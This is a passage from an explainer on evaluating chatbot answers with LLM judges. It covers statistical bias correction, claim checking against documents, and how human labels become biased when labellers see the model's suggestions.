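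Advice to label a fixed share of the data can mislead. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the items. That is plenty for 10,000 items, but for 300 items it could mean only 15 labels.

Lee and colleagues tested their correction formula on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges they tested made the estimate more precise than the same number of human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve precision.

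The largest study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The choice of prompt explained very little of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

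Baumann and colleagues also tried two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference. These brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Leaving the model out may be best for a small study whose main aim is to avoid false findings.

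### Checking claims against documents

Checking claims against documents gives a verdict on each one, which a corrected average can't. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, a model extracts the claims from a report sentence by sentence, retrieves documents where needed and judges whether they support each claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to use only the supplied evidence and to pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers. The prompt also allows the verdict "Not Enough Evidence", so the model doesn't have to guess when the documents don't settle a claim.

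A document is an external signal if no model wrote it and it settles the question. Suppose a chatbot tells a guest that a booking from 1 to 5 March lasts 4 days. If the client's terms state that the first and last days both count, they contradict the answer. If the terms state only that the client charges "per day from arrival to departure", a reviewer that tends to subtract the dates will read this as 4 days and report that the document supports the answer. That report is the reviewer's opinion, even though no model wrote the document.

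The verdict may also come from the model's memory. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models can settle many claims without any documents, and that their accuracy with documents depends on how the prompt arranges the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that when the evidence was missing, the internal activity of models told to judge strictly from it could drift towards the activity they show when judging from general knowledge. A training method called REAL reduced this drift, but it worked less well on a set of climate claims whose evidence was isolated sentences from several sources.

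Retrieval helps most where the model lacks the facts. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), retrieved documents raised the average score of a small model, Phi-4-mini, from 69.1 to 76.5 across nine sets of claims. The score measures how well the model separates true claims from false ones. Almost all of the gain came from four sets, including one on obscure facts (63 to 78) and one in many languages (51 to 73). On the other five, the score changed by no more than a point. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without documents, so a more knowledgeable reviewer can help more than retrieval.

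Bias can enter during the search as well. Some systems have a model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then look for real text that resembles it. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) points out that the model may write the evidence into this document from memory. If it remembers the fact wrongly, the search will favour pages with the same mistake. Searching with the user's question is safer than searching with any model's answer.

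A team can test whether its reviewer uses the documents. If the team deletes the decisive sentence, the verdict should change to "Not Enough Evidence". If the team changes "5 days" to "6 days" in a copy of the terms, the reviewer should reject an answer of 5. The team can also borrow the idea behind MirageCheck by having one session record the document's terms on booking length before another session compares them with the chatbot's answer. Neither precaution helps when the document is ambiguous, so a person should decide those cases.

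Claim checking and prediction-powered inference work well together. The claim checker flags individual answers, and people label a random sample of its verdicts to show how reliable those verdicts are.

### When people's labels repeat the model's bias

These corrections depend on human labels that are independent of the model, and the labels may not be independent if the labeller has seen the model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. On one set of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

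When people worked alone, their majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The suggestions didn't save time, though people felt more confident in their work.

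GPT-4 also scored much higher against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, with an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the independent labels. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers on a subjective task, so experts on a clearer task may be harder to sway. A second model would have been a poor check, because Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4 (0.62) more than with the independent human labels (0.44).

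Contaminated labels do particular harm to prediction-powered inference because they make the estimate less accurate while making it look more precise. Suppose the people labelling the 400 chatbot answers see the model's verdicts first and accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected. The 48 and 8 disagreements fall to 24 and 4, and the measured bias falls from 10 points to 5, so the corrected estimate is 73% instead of 68%. Because the labels agree with the model more often, the margin also shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.7, and the interval no longer includes 68%.

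The remedy is to hide the model's verdict until the person has recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does this and then compares the two, which can also reveal what people missed. In one case, the model correctly inferred that a speaker was vegetarian from the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", a clue the annotators had overlooked. If people are allowed to change their labels after seeing the model's verdict, the team should keep the original labels too. It should also review a sample of the cases where person and model agreed, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss the errors they share.

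People can share a model's bias without seeing its output. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) trained a predictor using only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons. This doesn't prove that the voters were biased, since the better answer may often be the longer or tidier one. But if people and the model both favour long answers, their labels will agree and the correction won't remove the bias. For factual questions, it helps to give labellers the relevant records and ask them something specific, such as whether the answer states the right cancellation deadline, instead of whether it is good.

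*A Judge Should Know What Changed* also asks researchers to report how they obtained each label, because nobody can work this out from the labels alone. A team that has inherited labels of unknown origin can have people relabel a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. If the model agrees with 93% of the old labels but only 86% of the new ones, the old labels are probably biased towards the model's verdicts, and the team should not use them to correct the model.
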